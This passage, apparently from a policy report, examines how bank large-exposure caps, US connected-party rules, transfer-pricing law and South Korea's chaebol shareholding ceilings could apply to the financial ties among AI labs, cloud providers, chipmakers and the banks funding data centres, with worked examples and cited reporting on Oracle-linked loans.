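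The AI companies differ sharply under the half-of-receipts test. OpenAI accounts for 11% of Microsoft's revenue, far too little to link the two. The largest of Anthropic's cloud contracts, with Google, makes up only about 13% of Anthropic's commitments. Oracle is a harder case because its contract with OpenAI averages $60 billion a year, while its entire revenue was about $57 billion in the year to May 2025. If OpenAI pays in full, it could provide about half of Oracle's revenue, and a bank that had lent to both would have to consider whether they still counted as separate borrowers. The answer could change during the life of a loan, even without a new contract.

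A bank can avoid the grouping if it shows its supervisor that the dependent company could find other customers or funders within a reasonable time. For data centres, this depends on the state of the market. *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Chicago Fed article, reports that only 1.6% of data-centre space was vacant in the first half of 2025, a record low. A bank could plausibly argue from this that an owner who lost one tenant would soon find another. But the same article warns that the buildings are often so specialised that replacing a tenant may be difficult or impossible. The exemption is therefore easiest to get in a boom, when lending is growing fastest, and the argument for it would probably stop holding when the first large tenant failed.

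Under the Basel framework, banks should also look for economic links whenever their exposure to one company exceeds 5% of Tier 1 capital, since fully investigating smaller exposures is not considered worth the effort. A bank could therefore lend 4% of its Tier 1 capital to each of seven data-centre owners with the same tenant, 28% in total, without triggering the check. It should still add the loans together if it knows about the common tenant, but the 5% rule does not require it to find out.

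### The US version

The United States adopted its cap through the Federal Reserve's *Single Counterparty Credit Limits for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2018). The rule originally covered banking groups with at least $250 billion of assets, all global systemically important US banks, and large foreign banks. The current text for domestic groups, the eCFR's *Single-Counterparty Credit Limits* (2018), covers the systemically important banks and two other classes of large banking group. The ceilings are the same 25% and 15%, but several details differ.

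| | Basel standard | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Undrawn part of a committed credit line | A fraction of the amount, at least 10% | The full amount, unless good collateral must back any drawing |
| Voting shares that link two borrowers | More than 50%, or other signs of control | 25% of any class |
| Sales to one hard-to-replace customer that link two borrowers | "A significant part" of output | 25% of output |
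| Time to fix a breach | "Rapidly" | Generally up to 90 days without penalty if outside events, such as a fall in capital, caused it |

How a cap treats credit lines matters because companies tend to draw on them just before they fail. The Chicago Fed notes that in a severe downturn, AI borrowers could draw on their lines before they stopped paying, so a bank would lose more than its outstanding loans suggest. The US rule already accounts for this, whereas Basel accounts for only part of it.

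The lower US threshold for voting shares could affect how banks treat Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27% in October 2025. If those shares carried ordinary votes, Microsoft would have controlled OpenAI under the US cap, and a bank with a sizeable exposure to either company would have had to combine its exposures to the two. Under Basel, a 27% stake would not be enough without further signs of control. Later funding rounds have probably reduced the stake, perhaps to below 25%.

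Under the attribution rule, a bank must treat a deal with one party as credit to another party to the extent that the second party receives the proceeds or benefits from them. This stops a bank from getting around a borrower's limit by lending to a shell company that passes the money to that borrower. Read literally, the rule would also count as credit to Nvidia any part of a loan that a neocloud spends on Nvidia's chips. But a supervisor would be unlikely to apply it that way, because Nvidia delivers chips in return and owes the bank nothing.

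The other provision covers vehicles backed by an outside company's promise. If that company's failure would reduce the value of a bank's investment in the vehicle, the bank must count the investment against the company as well as against the vehicle or its assets. One such vehicle leases Google's chips to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees its notes. A covered US bank that bought $2 billion of those notes would probably have to count $2 billion against Broadcom, in addition to its exposure to the vehicle and to the company whose payments support it.

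The rule also requires banks to count shares at market value. An investor under a US-style cap would therefore move closer to its limit whenever its stake rose in price, even if it invested no more money. Separate rules cover dealings between a bank and its affiliates.

### A worked example

Suppose a US bank has $100 billion of Tier 1 capital, which makes its cap $25 billion. It has lent a lab $9 billion and promised it another $5 billion on request. It has also lent $16 billion to the owner of a data centre, secured on the building. Under the US rule, the lab counts for $14 billion and the owner for $16 billion, both well under the cap.

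However, the lab pays 80% of the rent the owner collects. Each exposure is above 5% of the bank's capital, so the bank has to check whether the two borrowers are connected. Because of the rent, they count as one group with a combined exposure of $30 billion, or 30% of capital, which is $5 billion over the 25% limit. Under Basel, the undrawn $5 billion would be counted at 40%, so the total would be $27 billion and the excess $2 billion.

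The bank could sell $5 billion of the loans. Or it could get a chipmaker to guarantee $6 billion of the owner's loan, which would cut its exposure to the group to $24 billion. If the bank had already lent the chipmaker $10 billion, its exposure to the chipmaker would rise to $16 billion, still under the cap. Two more guarantees of the same size on other loans would raise that exposure to $28 billion, which is over the cap, and the bank would have to reduce it. The bank could also ask the Federal Reserve for temporary relief, arguing that the owner could promptly reduce its dependence on the lab, for example by taking on other tenants.

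If the lab failed, the bank would usually lose less than the exposure counted under the cap. Suppose the lab drew the whole credit line, then collapsed and repaid nothing, and the owner defaulted a few months later. If the bank recovered half of the owner's loan by selling the building, it would lose $22 billion of the $30 billion. The cap ignores that recovery because the Basel Committee wants the bank to survive even the largest possible loss.

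### What a cap leaves unchanged

Suppose the lab has a 4% chance of failing within a year. Once the bank has sold $5 billion of loans, the most it can lose falls from $30 billion to $25 billion, and the buyer could lose the other $5 billion. The cap has protected this bank and its depositors, but the lab is still 4% likely to fail, and the total loss if it fails is the same.

A cap may indirectly make a lab more or less likely to fail. If every bank were close to its limit, a lab that needed to refinance its debts might find no lender, which would make failure more likely. A lab that expected this might borrow less in the first place, which would make failure less likely. The 25% ceiling is the same for the safest company as for one about to default. The Basel Committee presents it only as a backstop to the capital rules, which do take the borrower's risk into account.

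The cap also does little about several groups failing together. Four borrowers at 25% each could wipe out a bank's entire Tier 1 capital even if the bank had complied with the law. This is unlikely for a bank with varied customers, but easier to imagine when all four borrowers depend on demand for AI.

In practice the legal cap rarely constrains banks. *Single Counterparty Credit Limits*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, summarises the Federal Reserve's analysis of the rule's impact. Under an earlier draft, US banks would have had to cut less than $100 billion of exposures, almost all of them between the largest institutions. Before issuing the final rule, the Federal Reserve found that the banks subject to it had very few exposures above even 5% of Tier 1 capital. Those findings date from 2018 or before, when demand for bank funding of data centres was far smaller than it is now.

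### The Oracle loans

In 2026 banks ran into limits on their exposure to a single company, Oracle. The developers building data centres for Oracle's OpenAI contract borrowed the construction money from banks. Normally one or two banks arrange a loan of this size, commit to the whole sum, and then sell most of it in pieces to other banks and investors. The arrangers earn fees and keep a modest share.

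Benzinga's *Why Oracle's AI Spending Spree Has Wall Street On Edge* relays an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that JPMorgan and other banks had struggled to sell billions of dollars of loans for Oracle data centers, because lenders had reached their limits on exposure to a single counterparty. The largest example was a $38 billion package for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months trying to spread parts of it more widely, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which draws on the Financial Times. EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks* explains that many potential buyers could not take on more Oracle exposure either, so the arrangers kept more of the debt than they had planned.

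The lender on such a loan is repaid from Oracle's rent, although Oracle was not the borrower, as with the property owner and tenant in the Basel text. A bank that has lent to five developers with Oracle as their tenant therefore has, for most purposes, a single borrower.

The limits were almost certainly the banks' own. The Decoder calls them internal limits, while Benzinga does not say which kind they were. The amounts involved also support this. JPMorgan has roughly $300 billion of Tier 1 capital, so its legal cap is around $75 billion per group. Gardizy's *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center* reports that the bank agreed to lend more than $7 billion for a data centre involving Oracle and the developer Crusoe, which is a little over 2% of its capital. Keeping the whole $38 billion package would have brought it to about 13%, which counts as a large exposure under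 Basel but is only about half the legal cap.

Banks set internal limits far below the legal one because they want to avoid a bad year as well as a collapse. They can also vary these limits by borrower, and will usually accept more exposure to a strong company than to a weak one. Oracle had weakened. Benzinga mentions its reliance on OpenAI and its higher debt and cash burn compared with its peers. Morgan Stanley's credit analysts thought Oracle would need more than $100 billion of further funding through 2027 and early 2028, on top of about $50 billion planned for 2026. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI’s Borrowing Binge* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had already risen to its highest since the global financial crisis.

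Internal limits are weaker than legal ones in that a bank can raise them whenever it likes. In this case, the banks seem mostly to have kept to their limits, even though the loans earned fees and Oracle was a large client. Nobody outside the banks knows what the limits were or how many exceptions the banks allowed.

### Where the risk went

The Decoder reports that some banks tried to sell their loans at a discount to buyers outside the banking system. If a bank sells $1 billion of loans at 98 cents on the dollar, it loses $20 million immediately but no longer bears the remaining risk. The buyer collects interest on the full $1 billion after paying $980 million, and takes the loss if the developer defaults.

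Others looked at a significant risk transfer, a form of insurance in which the bank keeps the loans and pays investors to bear part of the losses. In a typical deal, investors might cover the first $1 billion of losses on $10 billion of loans. Morgan Stanley was considering such a deal in December 2025, according to Bloomberg. Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026) reported that by early May 2026 JPMorgan and SMBC of Japan were also exploring transfers and private sales. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital told the Financial Times that he considered the data-centre versions riskier than usual. They cover a few big loans to a handful of operators, and a construction project can fail or go far over budget.

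The buyers and insurers include private credit funds, which themselves borrow from banks. Wells Fargo had about $36.2 billion of exposure to private credit firms in the first quarter of 2026, Citigroup had $22 billion at the end of 2025, and JPMorgan put its figure at $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Tally $100 Billion of Private-Credit Loans as Calm Urged* (2026). These loans finance all kinds of private credit, only some of it related to AI. Still, when a bank sells risk to a fund, part of that risk can return to the bank, or pass to another bank, through loans to the fund.

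Exposure that returns to a bank through a fund is safer, because the fund's own investors lose money first, but it can be recorded under a different name. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital puts $2 billion into a $20 billion fund, and the fund holds $1 billion of Oracle-linked loans. The bank's share of those loans is $100 million, which is below the look-through threshold of $250 million. The bank may therefore record the full $2 billion as exposure to the fund and none of it as exposure to Oracle.

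The limits also affected who rented the buildings. Benzinga reports that some lenders avoided projects with Oracle as tenant, and this pushed developers such as Crusoe to bring in Microsoft instead. Crusoe is the developer of the Abilene, Texas, campus that Oracle uses to serve OpenAI. The change of tenant made a default less likely, because Microsoft is a much stronger company than Oracle, whereas the loan sales and risk transfers only changed who would bear the loss.

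*A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) describes an unnamed holder who put about a dozen AI data-centre loans up for sale in November. One slice related to a site in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, a formal claim that events beyond its control had interfered with a contract. The sale was very small compared with the $38 billion package, and the holder may have been selling for reasons unrelated to Oracle.

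The Federal Reserve's November stability review found that the riskier slices of data-centre debt sit with high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (listed funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in a speech that such opacity can make a sell-off worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides".

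### Lending to a whole industry

A cap on each borrower does not limit what a bank lends to an industry. The Chicago Fed's article has the best public figures on this for AI, covering business loans by US banking groups with at least $100 billion of assets to three industries closely tied to AI (software, energy and semiconductors). By late 2025 these banks had committed about $450 billion to the three industries, up from about $250 billion in 2015, and borrowers had drawn about $150 billion of it. Over the same period, the three industries' share of the banks' total commitments to business borrowers grew from 9% to 13%.

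For the average bank, the loans already drawn came to 9% of Tier 1 capital and the full commitments to about 25%. The legal cap on exposure to one customer also happens to be 25%, but these commitments are spread over many companies and no cap applies to their sum. If every borrower drew its credit in full and repaid nothing, the average bank would lose about as much as it may legally risk on one customer. The Chicago Fed regards that as highly unlikely, because some borrowers would survive and the banks would recover something from the others.

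About 26% of the commitments to software companies, some $50 billion, went to borrowers rated B or below, compared with 13% of the banks' business lending as a whole. A rating that low means a real danger of default. Energy and chip companies were safer on this measure, but commitments to those two industries exceeded 20% of Tier 1 capital at about a third of the banks. In the article's scenario for how trouble could spread, software companies lose their investors and cut spending on infrastructure, and the chipmakers, data centres and power companies that had expanded to serve them then struggle with their own debts.

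These totals rely on industry codes, so they include software companies and electric utilities that have little to do with AI. They leave out loans to private credit funds, which the article says are hard to measure with regulatory data, and property loans. The article judges the large banks' data-centre lending immaterial as a share of capital, and cites an estimate of only $14.9 billion of bank lending in the year to September 2025. The $38 billion package for Oracle's sites was more than twice that, so either the estimate missed much construction lending or lending grew very quickly.

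The Federal Reserve's November review gives a larger figure of close to $1 trillion for the biggest US banking groups' exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, AI-related vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. The two counts include different borrowers, so the larger figure does not mean that the banks' exposure had doubled in a year. The wider count includes companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which could repay their loans even if AI disappointed badly. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) notes that the same review called the banking system sound, and that the exposures fall within the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, in which supervisors estimate what a large bank would lose if many of its borrowers got into trouble in the same recession. The life insurers and debt funds that hold the riskier slices of the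 debt do not take the test.

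## How connected-party rules work

A large-exposure cap limits how much a bank can lose on one customer, but it doesn't regulate the prices they charge each other. A cloud company could comply with such a cap and still sell computing too cheaply to a lab it partly owns, or pay too much for the lab's shares. Banks face the same temptation with companies that belong to their owners, and the United States has had a law to address this since 1933.

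Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act limits how much business a bank can do with its affiliates. Section 23B, which Congress added in 1987, governs the terms of that business. The Federal Reserve (2002) set out the detailed rules in Regulation W and explained that the two sections limit a bank's risk and its ability to pass its federal subsidy to affiliates. The subsidy is mostly the cheap funding banks get because the government insures their deposits. Cloud companies have no insured deposits, so only the concern about risk applies to them.

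### Who counts as an affiliate

A bank's affiliates are mainly the company that controls it and the other companies under the same owner. The Federal Reserve's *Transactions Between Member Banks and Their Affiliates (Regulation W)* (2024) lists three main signs of control: owning 25% of any class of voting shares, controlling the election of most directors, and having what the Federal Reserve judges to be a controlling influence. A shareholder with 25% of the total equity also counts as controlling the company, even if its shares carry no votes, unless it can persuade the Federal Reserve otherwise. Options, warrants and convertible notes normally count as shares.

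Connected-party limits mostly exempt a bank's own subsidiaries, because the law is aimed at money leaving the bank for the benefit of its owners, and money lent to a subsidiary stays within the bank's group. This exemption makes the rules awkward to apply directly to AI. If the cloud provider is treated as the bank and it controls the lab, then the lab is a subsidiary and the limits don't apply. They would apply if a parent company held the lab's shares and a separate cloud subsidiary sold the computing. Rule-makers would probably want to drop the exemption, because when a provider owns a quarter of a lab, the other shareholders get three quarters of the benefit of any favour it does the lab.

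Regulation W's closest match to a cloud company's stake in a lab is its test for merchant banking, in which a bank's parent invests in ordinary businesses. Such a business is presumed to be an affiliate once the parent owns 15% of its equity. The presumption doesn't apply if nobody from the parent sits on the company's board, or if an unrelated shareholder owns more than the parent and the parent has at most one person on the board. A cloud provider with 24% of a lab and no board seat would therefore be outside the rule.

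### Ceilings, collateral and bad assets

A bank's loans to an affiliate, guarantees for the affiliate, and purchases of the affiliate's shares, bonds or assets are "covered transactions". A bank may not enter into one if the total would exceed 10% of its capital for a single affiliate, or 20% for all affiliates together. Capital here means the sum of Tier 1 capital, Tier 2 capital (which includes some long-term debt) and certain reserves for loan losses.

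Loans and guarantees also need collateral. The Federal Reserve's *Section 23A. Relations with affiliates* requires collateral worth 100% of the loan if it is US government debt, and 130% if it is shares, leases, equipment or buildings. A $10 billion loan secured on chips would need $13 billion of chips. The statute requires the collateral to be sufficient "at all times", so if the chips' value fell to $9 billion within a year while the loan was still outstanding, the borrower would have to provide another $4 billion of collateral. The affiliate's own shares don't qualify, and intangible assets qualify only if the Federal Reserve approves. A lab would therefore need the Federal Reserve's approval to pledge its trained models, which may be the most valuable things it owns.

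A bank may not buy an affiliate's low-quality assets, such as loans more than thirty days overdue, unless it committed to the purchase before the affiliate acquired them. Without this ban, a bank's owner who also owned a mortgage company could have the bank pay face value for the mortgage company's bad loans. The equivalent in AI would be a cloud company rescuing a lab by taking over data-centre leases the lab no longer needed. The banking definition of low-quality assets was written for debts and would miss most such leases, so an AI rule would need its own definition.

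### A provider that owns a quarter of a lab

Suppose a cloud provider has $300 billion of capital and owns 25% of a lab, and the exemption for subsidiaries does not apply. The provider's ceiling for the lab is then $30 billion.

| Deal with the lab | Amount | Counts toward the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, bought for $12 billion | $40 billion in the provider's accounts | $40 billion |
| Credit line, not yet drawn | $5 billion | $5 billion |
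| Guarantee of the lab's rent | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Computing sold to the lab | $20 billion a year | Nothing, apart from unpaid bills |
| Fees paid to the lab for its models | $4 billion a year | Nothing |

The total is $51 billion, well over the ceiling. The provider could not lend the lab more money or guarantee more of its rent until the total fell below the ceiling, but it would not have to sell any shares. Regulation W counts shares at the price paid or their value in the accounts, whichever is higher. At the price paid, the total would have been only $23 billion. So a rise in the lab's valuation would reduce how much more support the provider could give.

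The accounting method could also put two providers with identical stakes on opposite sides of the ceiling. If the provider used the equity method, as Microsoft does for OpenAI, and the lab was losing money, the shares would count at the $12 billion paid.

The sale of computing is the largest flow of money in the table, but it does not count toward the ceiling. Section 23A limits what a bank puts at risk in an affiliate, and a seller that gets paid on time risks little. Section 23B does apply to the sale, because it covers services a bank supplies to an affiliate as well as money it pays to one.

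### When the money passes through someone else

A bank could get around the ceilings by lending to an outsider who hands the money to an affiliate. Section 23A prevents this with an attribution rule like the one in the US large-exposure cap. If a bank lends a developer $10 million and the developer pays $8 million of it to the bank's parent for land, the $8 million counts against the ceiling for the parent. The rule is broad enough that a customer could have triggered it by using the bank's card to buy something from a sister company, so the Federal Reserve exempted ordinary credit cards.

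Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The attribution rule exists to stop money leaking out of a bank, so it doesn't apply when the money returns to the investor itself rather than going to an affiliate. But if one company in a group bought the shares and its sister company sold the chips, the first would have to count the $10 billion as a deal with its sister, even though the economic bargain is the same.

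A regulator could write a version of these rules that counts money returning to the investor. Capping that amount would limit how much a supplier could recycle through its customers. If the worry is inflated sales, requiring the supplier to deduct the amount from revenue, as AMD must for the warrant it gave OpenAI, would be more direct.

Either version would run into the problem that money is interchangeable. Say a lab raises $30 billion, $5 billion of it from a chipmaker, and then buys $12 billion of that company's chips. The lab can say that other investors' money paid for the chips and the chipmaker's money paid for salaries. Nobody could prove otherwise, so a workable rule would probably have to presume that the chipmaker's money paid for the first $5 billion of chips.

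Some contracts involve no cash that could be traced. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic. The notes can only cover rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom for equipment, and Broadcom never pays out cash. They normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. If Broadcom were a bank and Anthropic its affiliate, the full $42 billion commitment would count toward the limit from the day of signing. Once Anthropic had used all of it, collateral in the form of chips would have to be worth $54.6 billion. But Broadcom appears to own far too little of Anthropic for the two to be affiliates. The seven companies that bought shares privately at the listing acquired only about 2.4% between them.

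Under Regulation W, a loan to an unrelated company starts to count toward the ceiling when that company becomes an affiliate, so signing the loan months before buying the shares would not exempt it. The bank need not call in the loan, but it cannot increase the loan while over the ceiling. If the bank made the loan after acquisition talks had begun, everything that counts must comply from the day the company becomes an affiliate.

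### What a market price would be

Section 23B requires terms that are substantially the same as those in comparable deals with outsiders, or at least as favourable to the bank. If there are no comparable deals, the bank must use terms that it would offer an outsider in good faith.

Suppose a provider's list price is $10 for an hour of one chip. A large customer with no ties to the provider pays $6 under a long contract, and the partly owned lab pays $5. Large customers rarely pay the list price, so the lab's discount from it proves little. The provider would have to justify the $1 gap between the lab and the other customer, perhaps by pointing to a longer commitment or payment in advance. Over a billion chip-hours, that gap comes to $1 billion.

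It would be hard to find the customer paying $6. Very few companies buy computing on the scale of a frontier lab, and the sellers have invested in several of those that do. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The contracts are also partly secret. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the price of each block of chips, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. US securities rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and that are not material. A supervisor could demand the full contracts, as bank examiners do, but investors and rival labs cannot. If no true comparison exists, the supervisor has only the good-faith test, which depends heavily on what the provider says it would have charged someone else.

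The price of one contract also means little without the others. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. Comparing them with Broadcom's 9% would not show that Amazon had made a gift, because the loans were meant to convert into shares. To judge whether the terms were fair, a supervisor would have to value both the right to convert and an unusual repayment clause, which lets Amazon recover the loans by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

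Cloud credit raises the question of whom the rule should protect. Suppose a provider buys 5% of a lab with credit that has a list price of $5 billion, implying a valuation of $100 billion. If other large customers pay 60% of list price, the credit is worth $3 billion and the implied valuation is $60 billion. Section 23B would permit this deal because its terms favour the provider, which is in the bank's position. But the lab would have sold its shares for less than it seemed, and anyone who relied on the $100 billion valuation would be misled.

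If the lab took the bank's place, a provider with 25% of the lab's shares would be its controlling owner. The lab could then accept any discount on computing but could not pay more than an independent customer would. A rule meant to protect the lab's independence would start with the lab in the bank's place, whereas one meant to protect the provider's shareholders would treat the discount as the problem. A rule that barred prices both above and below the market price would cover both cases, but it would need better price information than either one-sided rule.

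### Stakes just below the line

Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stop just short of it. According to Zinner, Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99%, much as Amazon's is capped at 12%, and Google can also waive its cap. Banking law doesn't apply to these stakes, so its 15% test can't be the reason for Google's figure. But the figure shows how precisely companies can set a stake when a round number matters to them.

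Regulation W offers some protection against investors structuring their stakes to stay below its ownership thresholds. Money that Google or Amazon cannot convert into shares because of a cap stays in Anthropic as interest-free notes. Since the investor could waive the cap and convert, a supervisor would probably count the notes as shares. Holding non-voting shares would not keep an investor with 25% of the equity outside the rules either. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that its non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

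Dilution is harder to deal with. If a provider owns 26% of a lab and the lab issues 5% more shares to other investors, the provider's stake falls to 24.8%. The provider has sold nothing and has as much money at stake as before, but it is now under the 25% line. This would happen often with labs that raise money several times a year.

Ownership tests also miss suppliers that have influence but no shares. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company behind the rival Grok models, Zinner reports. Payments are due to reach about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is available, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI was not among the suppliers that bought shares at the listing, but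 by cancelling it could do more damage to Anthropic in three months than most shareholders could.

Sales channels also create dependence. Cloud marketplaces, through which Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Because the three companies' combined share is below half, the half-of-receipts test that banks use to group borrowers would not link Anthropic to any one of them.

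The Federal Reserve can name any company a bank's affiliate if their relationship could make the bank's deals with that company worse for the bank. A regulator with the same power over AI companies could cover SpaceXAI even without a shareholding. The drawback would be that companies signing ten-year contracts would not know which of their partners the regulator might later name.

### Board approval and disclosure

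Many countries take their connected-party rules from the Basel Committee's core principles for bank supervision. The 2024 text, published by the BIS, defines related parties more broadly than US law does. Its definition covers a bank's subsidiaries, its major shareholders, its directors and senior managers, and their close families. The text also lists service contracts, construction contracts and leases among the transactions supervisors should watch. A bank may not give related parties better terms than it gives others, and its board must approve large or unusually risky transactions in advance. Directors with a conflict of interest must stay out of the decision.

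Under a connected-party rule, if a cloud provider were a major shareholder in a lab, the lab's board would have to approve the computing contract without any director who came from the provider. This is easy to require and doesn't depend on a regulator finding the right price. It works only if the remaining directors are independent and the lab has a real alternative supplier. A lab that would otherwise run out of computing within months might approve almost any terms.

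The Basel principles also call for exposure to related parties to be limited, backed by collateral, or deducted from capital. Any limit on total exposure to related parties must be at least as strict as the limit for a single outside customer, which is 25% of Tier 1 capital. The US limit of 20% for all affiliates is lower, but it uses a broader measure of capital.

All listed companies already have some related-party duties. A World Bank (2024) presentation describes the regime for banks as a mix of prudential, accounting and governance rules, and industrial companies face only the last two. In the United States, a listed company must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or a holder of more than 5% of a class of its voting shares has a material interest. Accounting standards separately require notes on material dealings with related parties, including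 companies the firm accounts for by the equity method. The company may not imply in these notes that the terms were arm's-length (what independent parties would have agreed) unless it can prove it. Nasdaq also requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review related-party transactions for conflicts of interest.

None of these duties limits the size of a deal or requires a fair price, and they have gaps that matter for AI. An investor whose shares carry no votes can fall outside the 5% test, and a private lab such as OpenAI owes the public no such disclosure. Even a very large listed investor can omit basic facts. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in one quarter without disclosing what percentage of the company it owned, which outside estimates put in the middle to high teens. A precise figure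 became public only because Anthropic had to publish a prospectus to sell shares. A preliminary version projected that Amazon would own 14.7% after the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

### The same question in tax law

Tax authorities have long had a version of the market-terms rule. Transfer pricing rules govern what related companies charge one another, so that a group can't move its profits to wherever they are taxed least. In April 2026 tax specialists told Bloomberg Law that the growing interdependence between technology companies and AI start-ups could lead tax agencies to ask whether the companies are related. Harshberger (2026) suggested in *Circular AI Deals Raise Control Issues* that tax departments might not have recognised the risk. These are warnings about what agencies might do, but they show that the question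 of when a supplier and its customer stop being independent also arises outside banking.

US tax law has no 25% line. The test in its regulations is whether one party controls the other in reality, whatever form the control takes. This makes the rules harder to avoid by stopping at 24.9%, but also harder for an honest company to tell whether they apply. Even two American companies can have a tax motive to misprice a deal. If a profitable cloud provider undercharges a loss-making lab, the provider reports less taxable income, and the lab may owe no tax on the benefit.

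Tax authorities also have ways to estimate a price when there is no comparable sale. One is to take the seller's costs and add the markup that similar independent companies earn. If an hour of chip time costs the provider $4 and similar companies add 25%, the estimate is $5. In the earlier example, the provider's price would pass this test, although comparing it with the other large customer's price gave an estimate of $6. Both methods are reasonable, but over a billion chip-hours their results differ by $1 billion.

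Disagreements of this kind can last many years. Harshberger's report mentions a US Tax Court dispute between Meta and the Internal Revenue Service. An earlier case between them, about rights that Meta, then called Facebook, transferred to an Irish subsidiary in 2010, was not decided until 2025. If a dispute over Anthropic's April 2026 contract with Amazon lasted that long, it would end about five years after the contract did.

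## Limits already tried on industrial companies

Banks face these limits because depositors and the state would bear much of the loss if a bank failed. Industrial companies have no depositors, but governments have several times limited the financial ties among them. Usually governments worried that a family or holding company could control a large part of an economy with little money of its own, and sometimes that connected companies would fail together. South Korea has capped companies' shareholdings, banned guarantees and banned loops of ownership, and the three measures have had very different results.

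### South Korea's ceiling on shareholdings

Korea's chaebol are groups of companies, such as Samsung and Hyundai, that one family controls. The family typically owns a large stake in only one or two core companies and controls the rest through chains of shareholdings that start with them. *Chaebol Policy for Suppression of Economic Power Concentration* (Kim 2013), a history written for the Korean government, describes a hypothetical group of three companies, each with 100 billion won of equity. The family owns 7% of each company, and each company owns 30% of the next in a ring. On paper the group has 300 billion won of equity, but 90 billion of that is the companies' holdings in one another. The family has put in only 21 billion, but it controls 37% of the votes in every company. Korean critics called the 90 billion "fictional capital".

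In December 1986, South Korea's National Assembly amended the Fair Trade Act so that a company in a large business group could hold shares in other Korean companies worth no more than 40% of its net assets. Net assets excluded equity contributed by affiliates, so a group could not raise the ceiling by circulating money among its companies. Unlike a bank's large-exposure cap, the ceiling applied to total shareholdings, so a company could put its whole allowance into one firm.

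Most Korean rules on business groups apply only between companies under the same control, so they would not cover a cloud company's 14% stake in a lab. Korea's ceiling on shareholdings would have covered such a stake, because it counted shares in any domestic company. But it ignored shares in foreign companies, so a US copy would leave out Nvidia's stake in the British neocloud Nscale.

Over the next 22 years the government changed the ceiling many times. These were the main changes, according to Kim:

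| From | Ceiling, as a share of net assets | Groups covered | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1987 | 40% | Thirty-two at first | Industrial rationalisation |
| April 1995, with three years to comply | 25% | Thirty largest | Infrastructure, "core" companies, companies with dispersed ownership |
| February 1998 | None | | |
| April 2001, with one year to comply | 25% | Thirty largest, then groups with 5 trillion won of assets | Restructuring, foreign investment, closely related businesses |
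| April 2005 | 25% | Groups with 6 trillion won | Subsidiaries of holding companies, good governance |
| July 2007 | 40% | Groups with 10 trillion won | As in 2005 |
| March 2009 | None | | |

The ceiling seemed to work at first, as the thirty largest groups' shareholdings fell from about 45% of their net assets when the law passed to 26.8% in April 1994. Kim doubts that this meant much. The average group grew from 16.3 companies to 19.7 between 1987 and 1992, and there was no sign that any family's control had weakened.

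The 25% ceiling would have been harder to meet. In April 1997, 171 companies would have had to shed 2.4 trillion won of shares to comply. They never did, because the Asian financial crisis reached Korea late that year. The thirty largest groups then owed an average of 5.18 won for every won of equity, and the new government told them to get below 2. A company can meet such a target by repaying debt or by issuing shares, and affiliates were willing to buy the shares. A company with 100 billion won of equity and 518 billion of debt could reach the target by selling an affiliate 160 billion won of new shares, without repaying any debt. The group as a whole would owe as much as before and have no new money.

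Korea's government abolished its ceiling on shareholdings in February 1998, weeks before a lower limit was due to take full effect, which made it easier for business groups to buy shares. It argued that Korean owners should be free to buy shares in their own companies now that foreigners could take them over. The thirty largest groups' shareholdings rose from 17.7 trillion won in April 1998 to 45.9 trillion two years later. Pressure to cut debt had led the groups into more circular shareholding. An AI rule that capped loans and guarantees but did not limit shareholdings could have the same effect on cloud providers and AI labs.

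Alarmed by the increase, the government restored the ceiling at 25% in December 1999. When companies had to comply fully, in April 2002, exemptions covered 46% of the shareholdings of the groups still subject to the ceiling. Two years later they covered 59%. Kim tracked the same large groups over these years and found that their shareholdings rose from 29.8% of net assets in 1999 to 38.1% in 2001, after the government had announced the ceiling's return. Shareholdings fell only later, when the rule was looser, so the rule is very unlikely to have caused the fall.

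Many exemptions rewarded companies for doing something else the government wanted, such as specialising, attracting foreign capital or reducing debt. The ceiling did not apply to Samsung in 2005 because its debts were low. Another exemption covered shares that would improve the international competitiveness of favoured industries. A government that capped AI investments would probably come under pressure to grant a similar exemption, since officials in several countries already describe AI as a race.

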